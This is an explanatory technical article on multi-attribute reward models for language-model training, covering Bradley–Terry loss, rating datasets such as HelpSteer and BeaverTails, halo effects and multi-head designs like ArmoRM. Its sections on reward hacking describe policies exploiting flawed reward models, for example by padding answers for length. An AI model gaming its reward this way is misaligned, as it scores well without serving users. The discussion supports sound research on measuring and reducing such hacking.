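# Multi-attribute and multi-objective reward models for language models

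## Scalar reward models and the case for several scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores late in the training of a language model, when it can already write fluent text but still has to learn which answers people want. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Most reward models are scalar, meaning they return one number for overall quality. A multi-attribute (or multi-objective) reward model returns several numbers, for named qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, and a further rule turns them into a decision.

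Multi-attribute models grew out of scalar ones. They share most of the machinery, and their designers set out to repair specific faults in it.

### How a scalar reward model works

The raw material is an ordinary language model, which reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and builds a vector of numbers for each one. Normally a final layer converts the last vector into a prediction of the next token. For a reward model, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a current textbook, describes it, developers keep the network that produces the vectors, called the backbone, and attach a small linear layer, called the head. The prompt and the answer go in together. The head takes the vector $h$ at the last token, which can carry information about everything before it, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

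$$r = w^\top h$$

Nearly all the model's capacity is in the backbone. Each head only projects the backbone's output vector onto a single direction, so adding more heads takes very little extra compute and memory.

The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one a rater preferred. To learn from them, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that the chosen answer $c$ beats the rejected answer $r$ by the difference between their scores,

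$$P(c \succ r) = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

and the Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$.

Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the rater had preferred the other answer, the probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the opposite preference, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

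The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a reward of 1.2 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

### Using the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score.

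Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective has two parts:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

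The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has drifted from the starting model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on that drift. Developers penalize drift because the reward model learned from a limited sample of answers, and its scores are least reliable on text unlike that sample. Best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the starting model, conventionally given as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for $n = 16$.

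### Reward hacking

A reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when the reward model's score rises without an improvement in real quality.

To detect it, researchers need a measure of quality that the policy does not train against. Human ratings would serve, but mapping out the effect takes a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller proxy models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score went on climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

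$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Past $d = \alpha/\beta$, the selected answers are worse than the starting model's. Raising the KL penalty in reinforcement learning did not lift the gold curve. It only halted the policy at an earlier point along it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

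How far optimisation can usefully go depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The best attainable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only about 40% over that range. Collecting more labels of the same sort is therefore an expensive way to improve the score, which is one reason to look for labels that carry more information each. Both experiments measure departure from a gold model, so they cannot detect errors that the gold model passes on to the proxy.

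Verbosity is the standard example of reward hacking. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO on three preference datasets and compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when length was held fixed. The share was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions. They then replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues concede that the judges may themselves have favoured longer answers.

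The length bias has since reversed in some models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, with the correct answer either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who suppresses a bias inside a single score cannot easily see when the correction has gone too far.

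Formal definitions of reward hacking differ on when it begins. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. On the best-of-n curve above, such drops in true reward begin at the peak. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reserves the term "reward hacking" for a policy whose true reward has dropped below that of the base policy, which on the same curve happens only at twice the peak's distance from the base policy.

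### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Running a full optimisation for every new reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually report accuracy on a fixed test set. For *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,985 prompts, each with one verified better answer and one worse one. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. The four main sections cover ordinary chat, chat with deliberately deceptive wrong answers, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). A fifth section, built from older preference test sets, counts at half weight.

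*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them new and from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. Outside the ties domain, the model must pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the chance level to 25%. The ties domain has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first benchmark.

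Benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model works in best-of-N selection better than it predicts results in PPO training. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results. In PPO training with 17 reward models, the link was weak. All decent reward models gave similar results, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after RLHF.

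Both benchmarks grade the final ranking of answers, so they also don't test a multi-attribute model's individual scores. A good result in the safety domain shows that the model's overall score ranks safe answers well, but not whether its separate "safety" score measures safety.

### What one number leaves out

Many datasets contain ratings, say from 1 to 5, and some of that information is lost when developers convert the ratings into preference pairs before training. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair rated 1 against 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 against 3. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore treats large and small differences in rating alike.

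A scalar model can recover some information about the strength of preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that pairs with a large gap in ratings needed a large gap in scores. With margins of 4 and 1 for the two pairs and a current score difference of 0.8 in each, the losses are no longer equal but become 3.24 and 0.80. However, Lambert's textbook reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because its benefit shrank with scale, so the strength of preference may matter less than it first appears.

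The reasons for a preference are hard to recover from a single score. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, describes human preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the scalar reward as lossy compression: a flawed proxy can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce.

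An invented example shows the problem. A user asks about mixing household cleaners. Answer A is long and detailed but plays down a dangerous combination, while answer B is brief and leads with the warning. Raters score both answers from 0 to 4 on several attributes. One is verbosity, where a higher score means a wordier answer, not a better one.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Verbosity |
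|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Answer B | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

A plain average gives A 2.725 and B 2.70. With those averages as rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 50.6%, close to a coin toss, although the answers differ greatly on safety. If a rater marks B as better, the label is equally consistent with a preference for safe answers and a preference for short ones. A scalar model can learn which preference was behind the label only from other pairs, in which the safer answer is not also the shorter one.

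### Three claims for several scores

Advocates of multi-attribute reward models claim that they are easier to interpret, easier to steer and harder to exploit.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue for interpretability with a hypothetical reward that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length. A developer who could see that breakdown would immediately spot the verbosity bias. This holds only if the "helpfulness" score does not itself respond to length, and they report in the same paper that most of their attribute scores correlated strongly with verbosity. Developers can test for this problem by checking whether each score follows its own attribute when the others stay fixed.

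Steerability relies on the same breakdown. After seeing the 60% figure, the developer sets the weight on length to zero. The claim of steerability holds only if changing an attribute's weight changes the trained policy's behaviour on that attribute, without large side effects elsewhere.

The robustness claim is newer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, note that earlier work had concentrated on interpretability and steerability. They reason that a policy facing several scores must improve on all of them together, which makes it harder to find a poor answer that still scores well. A serious objection is that once a rule has added the scores up, the policy is again maximising one number. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of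 them is constant, and this applies equally to a weighted sum of attributes. Robustness can therefore only be a matter of degree, judged by whether the gold score peaks later or higher than it does with a scalar model under equal optimisation.

### Where a reward can be split

A developer can divide the reward at several points, and a split at one of them does not require a split at the others.

Developers can separate attributes in the labels by having raters score each one. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, has separate ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but developers often average these into a single preference before training, which loses the separate scores. Developers can also separate attributes within the model by connecting one backbone to several linear heads, each of which scores one attribute. Since every head receives the same vector,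 a flaw in the backbone can affect all the scores. Using a separate model for each attribute avoids that dependence but requires running several networks on every answer.

Designers can also choose how to combine the attribute scores. The weights can be fixed in advance or vary with the prompt, as in ArmoRM, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, where a small gating network sets them. An attribute can also be left out of the sum and used as a constraint on training, as harmfulness is in Safe RLHF. Under a strict enough safety limit, a harmful answer fails however helpful it is.

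## Choosing attributes and collecting ratings for them

A multi-attribute reward model can learn to distinguish correctness from verbosity only if its training labels do. Raters, either people or other language models, assign these labels by following written instructions. The choice of attributes and the wording of the instructions therefore determine much of what each score means.

### From complaints to attributes

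NVIDIA has documented this process in detail for its HelpSteer datasets. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) based the attributes in *HelpSteer* on the faults of an earlier dataset, Open Assistant, in which people had rated answers for quality, creativity and humour. Most of its answers were helpful, but some were factually wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. Wang and colleagues turned these faults into four attributes, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and added overall helpfulness as a fifth. They left out creativity and humour, which suit a story but can spoil a formal business reply. In Open Assistant, creativity had a correlation of only 0.34 with quality, and humour had a correlation of −0.10.

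About 200 raters then scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on every attribute, after a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample answers. The guidelines describe each level in words, and the lowest, middle and highest are roughly as follows.

| | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of the request | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way | Fully in line with the spirit of the request |
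| Correctness | All wrong, or the task not attempted | A mix of right and wrong, perhaps with details missing | Fully accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | A little unclear or inconsistent | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language a child can follow | Language for someone who has finished high school | Language of an expert in the field |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Average length for the request | Very long for the request |

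The first three attributes are scored from bad to good. Complexity and verbosity only describe the answer, and whether a score of 4 is desirable depends on the user. Verbosity is also judged relative to the prompt, so two answers of the same length can get different scores.

HelpSteer's attribute definitions overlap. Correctness includes covering everything the prompt asked for, so it overlaps with helpfulness. One training example in the guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and one sample answer copies the passage's first sentence. That sentence is true and clear, and it gets 4 for coherence, but it gets only 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. Coherence includes the absence of repetition, so it overlaps with verbosity.

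### Ratings or comparisons

HelpSteer's raters scored each answer separately on each attribute, rather than comparing two answers and picking the better one. Wang and colleagues preferred ratings because the work grows in proportion to the number of answers. With five attributes, four answers to a prompt need 20 ratings, while comparing every pair needs 30 judgements. With eight answers, it's 40 ratings against 140 judgements. A rating also indicates how good an answer is by itself, whereas the winner of a comparison may just be the less bad of two wrong answers.

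Comparisons, however, pick up smaller differences than separate scores do. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two answers and then say which they preferred and by how much. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, but when the two scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. Raters compared overall quality, so these results don't show how much finer a comparison of correctness alone would be.

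Some datasets contain separate comparisons for each attribute. In MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses in some experiments, four people compare each of 10,461 response pairs on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as overall. Two of the four have a graduate degree in the relevant field. Language models can also make these comparisons. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) includes a prompt that asks a model to pick the better answer separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and other aspects.

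NVIDIA later returned to a single overall judgement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected one comparison for each of 40,476 samples, plus a reason of one or two sentences. Annotators can use these reasons to mention qualities that a fixed list of attributes would leave out, but someone has to convert the reasons into numbers before an attribute head can be trained on them.

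### Human raters and language-model raters

Human ratings are noisy at first. For *HelpSteer2*, the second dataset in the series, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer. They measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement on helpfulness began at 0.465 and rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three closest ratings of each answer. Dropping prompts with large remaining disagreements on helpfulness raised it to 0.791. The team discarded about half of all annotations, leaving 21,362 rated answers, two for each prompt.

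Part of that improvement comes from the selection itself, since agreement rises when a team removes the raters who disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some of those raters may have been careless, but others may have wanted different things from an answer.

Language-model raters are cheaper than human raters. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) collected four answers to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, score them from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 received a written description of each score level and all four answers together, and had to give a rationale for each score.

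As with HelpSteer, the rating instructions can make attributes overlap. Under the updated honesty template in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the rater checks whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, and counts phrases such as "I guess" as signs of uncertainty. A rater that wrongly believes a claim will therefore misjudge both truthfulness and honesty.

To check GPT-4 against people, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (55% to 58%), so by this measure it was as good as another student. It agreed with the majority of the students 68.6% of the time. But the students judged only which answer was better overall, so the comparison did not check the four attribute scores.

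Cui and colleagues also compared two reward models on human preference data. The one trained on averaged attribute scores reached 71.0% accuracy, and the one trained on a single overall score reached 69.9%. Cui and colleagues accept that this small gain may come from how GPT-4 viewed the answers rather than from splitting the judgement into attributes. GPT-4 saw four answers side by side when it scored attributes, but only one at a time when it gave overall scores.

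HelpSteer3 objects to labels from GPT-4 because the model's accuracy, 86.0% on RewardBench, limits their quality and because it favours answers like its own. The accuracy objection has weakened as models have improved, but a more capable model may still be biased towards answers like its own.

### Labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately

HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have no attribute for safety. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed the labelling scheme in *BeaverTails* around it, and more than 70 crowdworkers applied the scheme in two stages. In the first stage, a worker checks a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and marks the pair as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. In the second stage, the worker ranks several answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Safe answers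 must always rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness.

Workers rank answers for helpfulness without considering harm, so a thorough recipe for an illegal drug counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. For the question about household cleaners in the previous section, a worker could rank answer A first for helpfulness and answer B first for harmlessness, and the data would record both judgements.

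Workers agreed on the safe or unsafe label 81.7% of the time, but only 62.4% of the time on helpfulness rankings and 60.9% on harmlessness rankings. Chance agreement on a choice between two answers is about 50%, so the individual rankings are noisy. Ji and colleagues still managed to separate the two qualities. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness labels, and the helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with the safe or unsafe label. Their data suited this because the prompts came from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, so they included many cases where the two qualities conflict.

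### What a correlation of 0.943 implies

HelpSteer2 has far fewer conflicts between helpfulness and correctness. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets, the share of variance that the HelpSteer2 correlation implies, and the final agreement between HelpSteer2's raters.

| | HelpSteer correlation | HelpSteer2 correlation | Shared variance, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement, HelpSteer2 |
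|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 89% | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 25% | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 3% | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.4% | 0.548 |

A separate correctness score adds little in HelpSteer2, because correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943 and so share $0.943^2 \approx 0.89$ of their variance. Helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.27 points. Once the correctness score is known, the remaining standard deviation is $1.27 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.89}$, or about 0.42 points. That is less than half a step on the scale, and some of it is rating noise.

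In the original HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues found that their four specific attributes together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone has a correlation of 0.853 with helpfulness and so explains $0.853^2$, or 72.7%, of the variance. The other three attributes add 0.3 percentage points.

Experiments with trained models are less clear-cut. HelpSteer2-Preference compared a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings alone, which scored 93.0 on RewardBench, with one trained on all five attributes, which scored 92.4. However, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on HelpSteer to write answers that match given attribute scores, then repeated the training with each attribute left out in turn. Leaving out correctness reduced the model's score on MT Bench, a test of 80 two-turn conversations, from 7.54 to 6.92, the largest drop for any single attribute.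 This is weak evidence because the test is so small, but it suggests that the part of correctness not shared with helpfulness can still be useful.

Accurate ratings of correctness and helpfulness should rise and fall together, because wrong answers are seldom useful and the guidelines treat completeness as part of correctness. A high correlation between the two therefore does not mean the raters made a mistake.

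The correlation also depends on which answers are in the sample. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.853 to 0.943 to stronger models. Nearly every answer in HelpSteer2 is coherent (the average score is 3.64 out of 4), so factual accuracy does more to separate good answers from bad ones. The correlation for coherence fell because an attribute that barely varies cannot explain much of the difference between answers. Coherence would matter a great deal in a sample with garbled answers.

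### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence their ratings of separate attributes. Psychologists have studied it since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. A rater who likes an answer may give it a higher correctness rating without checking the facts. Ratings of different attributes can therefore be positively correlated either because of the halo effect or because the attributes are actually related, and the correlations alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

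HelpSteer2's agreement figures suggest that shared rating errors contribute to the 0.943 correlation between helpfulness and correctness. If errors in the two scores were independent, they would keep the correlation below 1 even if the attributes were identical. Roughly, if the kappa of 0.79 is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of $3 \times 0.79 / (1 + 2 \times 0.79)$, or 0.92, which is also the highest correlation that independent errors would allow. Shared errors need not come from a halo effect, because a rater who misses a factual mistake will overrate both attributes even when judging each one separately.

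A cleaner test uses answers whose true quality on an attribute is known. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark answers for ten types of error, and included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These misplaced answers deserved a penalty for relevance, but the crowdworkers also marked them down for factuality and self-contradiction, which don't change when an answer is moved to another prompt. They did not mark them down for repetition or formatting, so the halo effect affected only some attributes.

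An assertive tone can also mislead raters. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively. They checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive.

Changing the rating procedure can also change the ratings of the same texts. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had crowdworkers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Workers saw either one criterion per task or all five. Rating all five together reduced the average variance across one worker's ratings of the same text from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles.

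These are drops of 37% and 28%, consistent with a halo effect, though other factors may have contributed. The variance of a worker's ratings across different texts also fell, by 21% and 11%, which suggests that workers gave fewer extreme scores in general when they had five ratings to fill in. Some workers also took part in both conditions, and the single-criterion tasks ran on different days, so day-to-day inconsistency may have inflated the variance in the single-criterion condition.

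With enough raters and texts, a statistical model can remove the legitimate reasons for scores to move together. In simplified form, the score that rater $j$ gives text $i$ on criterion $m$ is

$$x_{ijm} = q_i + s_j + c_m + e_{ijm}$$

where $q_i$ is the text's overall quality, $s_j$ the rater's leniency, $c_m$ the easiness of the criterion and $e_{ijm}$ the residual. The average correlation between one rater's residuals on different criteria is the residual halo. It is positive when a rater who scores a text above expectation on one criterion tends to do so on the others.

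*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied a more elaborate version of this model to 12 language models that scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five criteria. Their raw scores on different criteria had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good writers tend to be good at several things. Residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

Those values depend strongly on the calibration, which is the set of raters and essays used to fit the statistical model. At first the language models looked worse than trained people, whose residual halo on two sets of English essays ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. Sunkavalli then had the language models score the same English essays and fitted people and language models together. The people's values rose to between 0.36 and 0.59, although their ratings had not changed, and no language model exceeded the more halo-prone person on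 either set. Sunkavalli considers this second comparison the better estimate but leaves open whether people or language models show more halo. A figure such as 0.264 therefore can't serve as a general threshold for acceptable ratings.

### Decisions before training

There is no standard number of attributes. *PReMISE* (2026) lists three criteria for HelpSteer3, nine for UltraFeedback and one, safety, for HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset. To test a new attribute, developers can rate a few hundred answers on it and check how much it improves a prediction of overall quality based on the existing attributes. If it adds almost nothing, they can drop it or narrow its definition, for instance by limiting correctness to factual errors and rating completeness separately.

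Two attributes may agree on 95% of ordinary prompts but differ on the few dangerous ones for which the developer wanted a separate score, and an average over all prompts can hide this. Before dropping an attribute, it is worth collecting prompts chosen to make the two ratings differ, as in BeaverTails.

Rating each attribute in a separate pass reduces halo but can make ratings less accurate. In Sunkavalli's test on a subset of the essays, giving a language model one criterion per call cut the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell in five of six models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the halo literature as a reason to make one-criterion judgements its main method. However, in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve language-model judges, separate calls lowered macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each class of verdict equal weight) by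 3.0 points when the judges had to write rationales and by 0.2 points when they did not.

Human ratings also cost more when each attribute is rated in a separate pass. Ito and Kashima paid $0.05 for a task with all five criteria and $0.02 for a task with one, so five separate ratings cost twice as much. A developer on a limited budget could use a separate pass only for the attribute that most needs an independent rating, such as safety, and collect the other ratings together.

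Before training, developers should check the correlation between every pair of attributes, not only each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. They should also calculate these correlations on score differences between answers to the same prompt, because best-of-$n$ selection uses those differences. They should check correlations with answer length in characters too. If two attributes seem suspiciously correlated, raters can score a sample of the answers again, one attribute at a time. A sharp drop in the correlation suggests a halo effect, while a correlation that remains is more likely to be real, although a strong first impression can still affect ratings made in separate passes. The trained heads may add correlations, so developers should also test the model's scores, even if the labels are clean.

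## Training the scorers: one shared network or separate models

A developer can use the ratings to train one network that scores every attribute through separate heads, or to train a full network for each attribute. Sharing one network takes far less compute, but it risks interference, where training on one attribute makes the network worse at scoring another.

### Multi-head regression

Shared designs commonly use multi-head regression. The backbone turns a prompt and answer into a feature vector $h$, just as in a scalar reward model, and each of the $k$ attributes has its own linear head with a weight vector $w_i$. The predicted rating for attribute $i$ is

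$$\hat{r}_i = w_i^\top h$$

Training reduces the squared error between these predictions and the raters' actual ratings $r_i$:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i\,(\hat{r}_i - r_i)^2$$

The mask $m_i$ equals 1 if the answer has a rating for attribute $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, which lets developers merge datasets that cover different attributes. Suppose the long answer about household cleaners comes from a dataset without safety ratings. Its ratings for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, rescaled from 0–4 to 0–1, are 0.875, 0.85 and 0.75. If the model predicts 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, the loss is 0.0056 + 0.0100 + 0.0225, or about 0.038, whatever the safety head predicts. Recording the missing safety rating as 0 would train the safety head to score unrated answers as dangerous.

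Training with squared error also ties each score to the rating scale, whereas Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. A regression head's prediction of 0.85 for correctness corresponds to the same rating on any prompt.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who trained the HelpSteer2 reward models this way, see another advantage in attribute ratings. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a model trained on pairs may score length as if it were quality. They expect a model that also predicts verbosity to separate the two. The backbone could plausibly learn separate features for length and quality, but the loss does not stop the helpfulness head from using length if it helps predict the helpfulness ratings.

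Whether the heads affect one another depends on whether the backbone is also learning. The gradient that reaches the feature vector is a sum over the heads:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = 2\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i\,(\hat{r}_i - r_i)\,w_i$$

If the helpfulness and safety errors push $h$ in opposite directions, the two terms partly cancel and neither head gets the features it needs. If they push $h$ in the same direction, the terms reinforce each other, and an attribute with few ratings can benefit from features learned partly from another attribute's ratings.

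With a frozen backbone, $h$ never changes, so the loss splits into $k$ independent regressions. Each head learns the same weights it would if trained alone, so the heads can't interfere with or help each other during this stage.

### ArmoRM's first stage

ArmoRM uses a frozen backbone. Wang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other researchers had already trained as a scalar reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They stored its feature vectors for the rated answers, then used standard linear regression on a CPU to fit 19 linear heads that predict the ratings from those vectors. The ratings came from eight datasets.

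| Dataset | Examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One general score |
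| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | One score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own (adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following) |

Wang and colleagues rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. They kept similar attributes separate when the raters and instructions differed. For instance, people rated helpfulness in HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated it in UltraFeedback, so ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads. Its 19 outputs therefore cover fewer than 19 distinct qualities.

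Almost every head was trained on only one dataset. The safety head was trained only on BeaverTails examples, which come from attempts to provoke harmful answers, so its score for an ordinary mathematics answer is an extrapolation. No example has both a BeaverTails safety label and a HelpSteer correctness rating, so the datasets provide no direct evidence of how the two vary together.

Freezing the backbone also prevents the size of one dataset from affecting a head that learns from another. The eight datasets contain about 1.9 million individual ratings, of which UltraFeedback supplies 64% and BeaverTails 1.6%. If the backbone were trained on all these ratings with equal weight, UltraFeedback would dominate the changes to the shared features, and a developer would have to rebalance the data to protect performance on safety.

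A linear head is limited to information that a weighted sum can extract from the feature vector. ArmoRM's backbone had learned to predict overall preferences, so it may have discarded details that matter for one attribute but seldom decide which answer people prefer.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models avoid this limit because Wang and colleagues trained the whole network along with five linear heads. On the four main sections of RewardBench, the model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8 and the one with 340 billion scored 92.0. ArmoRM, which has a frozen backbone and only 8 billion parameters, scored 90.8. A frozen backbone can therefore be competitive, but these scores don't show that freezing is better, because the models also learned from different data and ArmoRM's overall score depends on its gating network.

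The gating network also makes ArmoRM's main comparison harder to interpret. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench with the fifth section included, against 83.6 for the scalar model that supplied its backbone. Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on preference pairs from ten datasets, including several that the heads were not trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 5.4-point gain came from the 19 heads.

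*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) holds more of these factors fixed by comparing several kinds of head on the same backbone and ArmoRM data. ArmoRM averaged 62.3 across a set of reward-model benchmarks. A diffusion head, which generates scores by gradually removing noise and so represents a distribution of possible scores, averaged 66.2 with 19 attributes and 65.8 with a single preference score. Changing the type of head therefore raised the average by 3.9 points, while going from one output to 19 raised it by 0.4. The training data also differed in the second comparison, since the 19-output version learned from ratings and the single-output version from preference pairs, but the result gives little reason to expect better rankings just from adding attributes.

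### What sharing saves

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produces feature vectors of 4,096 numbers, so 19 linear heads need $19 \times 4{,}096 = 77{,}824$ weights, about 0.001% of the number in the backbone. Nineteen separate models of the same size would have 152 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they would take 304 gigabytes of memory instead of 16, and each answer would pass through 19 networks instead of one. The difference matters most in reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score every answer the policy generates.

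Separate models are much more practical for two attributes, since they only double the memory and compute. Training compute follows the same pattern, but freezing the backbone reduces it further. Once a developer has stored the feature vectors, adding a twentieth attribute takes only another linear regression.

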